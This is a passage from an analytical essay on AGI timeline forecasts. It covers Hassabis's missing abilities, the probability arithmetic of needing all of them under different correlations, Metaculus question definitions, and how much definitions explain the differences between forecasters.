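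Optimists' forecasts have also missed their dates, including Amodei's for coding and, so far, Douglas's for continual learning. The closed gaps that people remember are a biased sample, because benchmarks with public leaderboards attract money and effort, and abilities such as founding a school of painting have no leaderboard.

Hassabis himself gave the best reason to doubt the second premise. He said on the Davos panel that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a program can verify the output, while checking a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment, which takes time. He said that coming up with the question or theory is "much much harder" still. Almost all the gaps that closed quickly were in areas where developers could check the answers easily.

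His January 2025 list can be roughly tested because it came with a forecast of three to five years. By October 2026, between a third and three-fifths of that time had passed. Reasoning had improved greatly, at least on problems with checkable answers. Consistency was much better in mathematics but still poor in everyday requests with a hidden requirement. Agents could work for hours but not for years. Memory depended mostly on notes and long context windows, and nearly all the discoveries had started from questions people had chosen. Only one of the five gaps had mostly closed. That would be behind schedule if gaps closed at a steady pace, but the Pong story is a reason to doubt that they do.

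AI may also speed up its own development, in which case forecasts based on past progress are too pessimistic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis as head of DeepMind, credits its recent progress to AI systems that help build their successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He has products to promote, and he says that human oversight remains essential. Amodei, who expects more from AI-assisted AI development than almost anyone, concedes that AI cannot speed up some parts of it, such as chip manufacturing and training time.

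### The arithmetic of "all"

Suppose five abilities are missing, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If they are independent, the chance of having all five by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they can only arrive together, it is 50%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of each ability and still give probabilities of AGI that differ by a factor of 16.

Most realistic cases lie between these extremes. The table assumes that progress towards each ability follows a bell curve and that the correlation is the same for every pair of abilities. The last column is included because Hassabis does not seem sure that his list is complete, which is a complaint made in the forum post.

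| Correlation between abilities | Chance of all five by 2030 | Chance of all ten by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 23% |
| 1 (all together) | 50% | 50% |

There are good reasons to expect progress on the different gaps to be strongly correlated. All the abilities depend on the same investment and computing power, which Hassabis calls the biggest bottleneck both for scaling systems and for testing new ideas. A war or a long pause in training would delay them all. Some abilities may also depend on others. Hassabis thinks long-term planning will need a world model, and a system that learned continually could correct more of its own inconsistencies. If AI research becomes largely automatic, whatever works on one gap should help with the rest.

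A perfect correlation is much less plausible, because the abilities have not arrived together so far. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale without any gain in long-term memory storage. Different abilities also face different obstacles. A developer can't work out how to reward a good research question just by adding computing power. If each of five abilities has a 50% chance, a chance of roughly 15–30% for all of them is therefore more reasonable than either 3% or 50%. The 50% is only an assumption, and the real figure could be very different, particularly for invention.

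The same reasoning works for dates, since AGI in the strict sense arrives with the last missing ability. Suppose each of the five missing abilities has the same fixed chance of arriving each year, with a median arrival four years from now, in late 2030. If they arrive independently, the median date for the last one is almost 12 years away, around 2038. Most people who expect each gap to close in about four years would not guess that this puts AGI eight years later.

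A forecaster who is confident that AGI will arrive must also be at least as confident that machines will have each ability it requires. Hassabis sees a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, so he must see at least as good a chance of a machine that can produce something like general relativity by then. Someone who gives a 50% chance to a machine having all five abilities must give each one at least 50%, or about 87% if the abilities are independent and equally likely.

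The forum post proposes that people forecast each missing ability separately, and suggests that most would then give later dates for AGI. They probably would, but some of the change could be a mistake, because people who multiply the chances as if the abilities were unrelated will be too pessimistic. It would be better to ask which ability they expect last, and when, because they can't consistently expect AGI before that date.

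### How much the definition explains

A third argument is that these disputes are mostly about words, because forecasters mean different things by AGI and a stricter definition takes longer to satisfy. On this view, the definition largely determines the forecast date, as Legg has often found.

The forecasting website Metaculus comes close to a controlled test, because it asks about two definitions of general AI. For its "weakly general" question, a single system has to pass four tests:

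- a conversation test in the style of Turing's, in which judges try to tell it from a person;
- a set of sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret;
- the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, learned from the screen in under 100 hours of play.

The "first general AI" question has harder tests than the weaker version, including a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine and the assembly of a model car from its instructions. On 26 July 2026, the forecast was 23 August 2028 for the weaker version, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. Since the crowds were similar and the forecasts were taken on the same day, most of the four-year difference presumably comes from the definitions.

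Neither question is close to Hassabis's standard. Neither requires invention, and the model car task requires a robot, which few other definitions of AGI do. The detailed conditions also affect the forecast dates. For example, the weaker question requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers who train on much of the internet may find this hard to meet, however good their system is at mathematics.

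The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a demanding version of AGI, a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so saying they expect AGI in 2050 overstates their confidence.

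| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Nobel-level ability across many fields | 2026–27, or not much later |
| Metaculus, weakly general | One system that passes four fixed tests | August 2028 |
| Hassabis | Every human cognitive ability, at the highest level | 2028 or 2029 |
| Marcus | The same as Hassabis | Not this decade |
| Metaculus, first general | Harder tests, one of them physical | October 2032 |
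| Karpathy | Any economically valuable task | About a decade away |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than the top tenth's threshold in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

The forecast dates don't depend mainly on how strictly AGI is defined. Hassabis has the strictest definition in the table and one of the earliest dates. A system that met his standard would almost certainly also outperform a 90th-percentile lawyer or accountant, so AGI as the institute defines it should arrive no later than AGI as he defines it. Yet the institute's experts expect it about two decades after his date. The need for most of the panel to agree may add some delay, but hardly 20 years, so the experts must expect much slower progress than Hassabis does.

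Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. Marcus and Hassabis share a definition but disagree about the date, and Hassabis moved his own date by four years in 2026 without changing his definition. The argument holds for comparisons like the one on Metaculus, and for part of the difference between Amodei's "almost all" and Hassabis's "all". It doesn't explain the widest disagreements, which are about how quickly the hardest abilities will arrive. The institute's panel has underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would improve, so its 2050 forecast may well be too late, but progress has been fastest on benchmarks.
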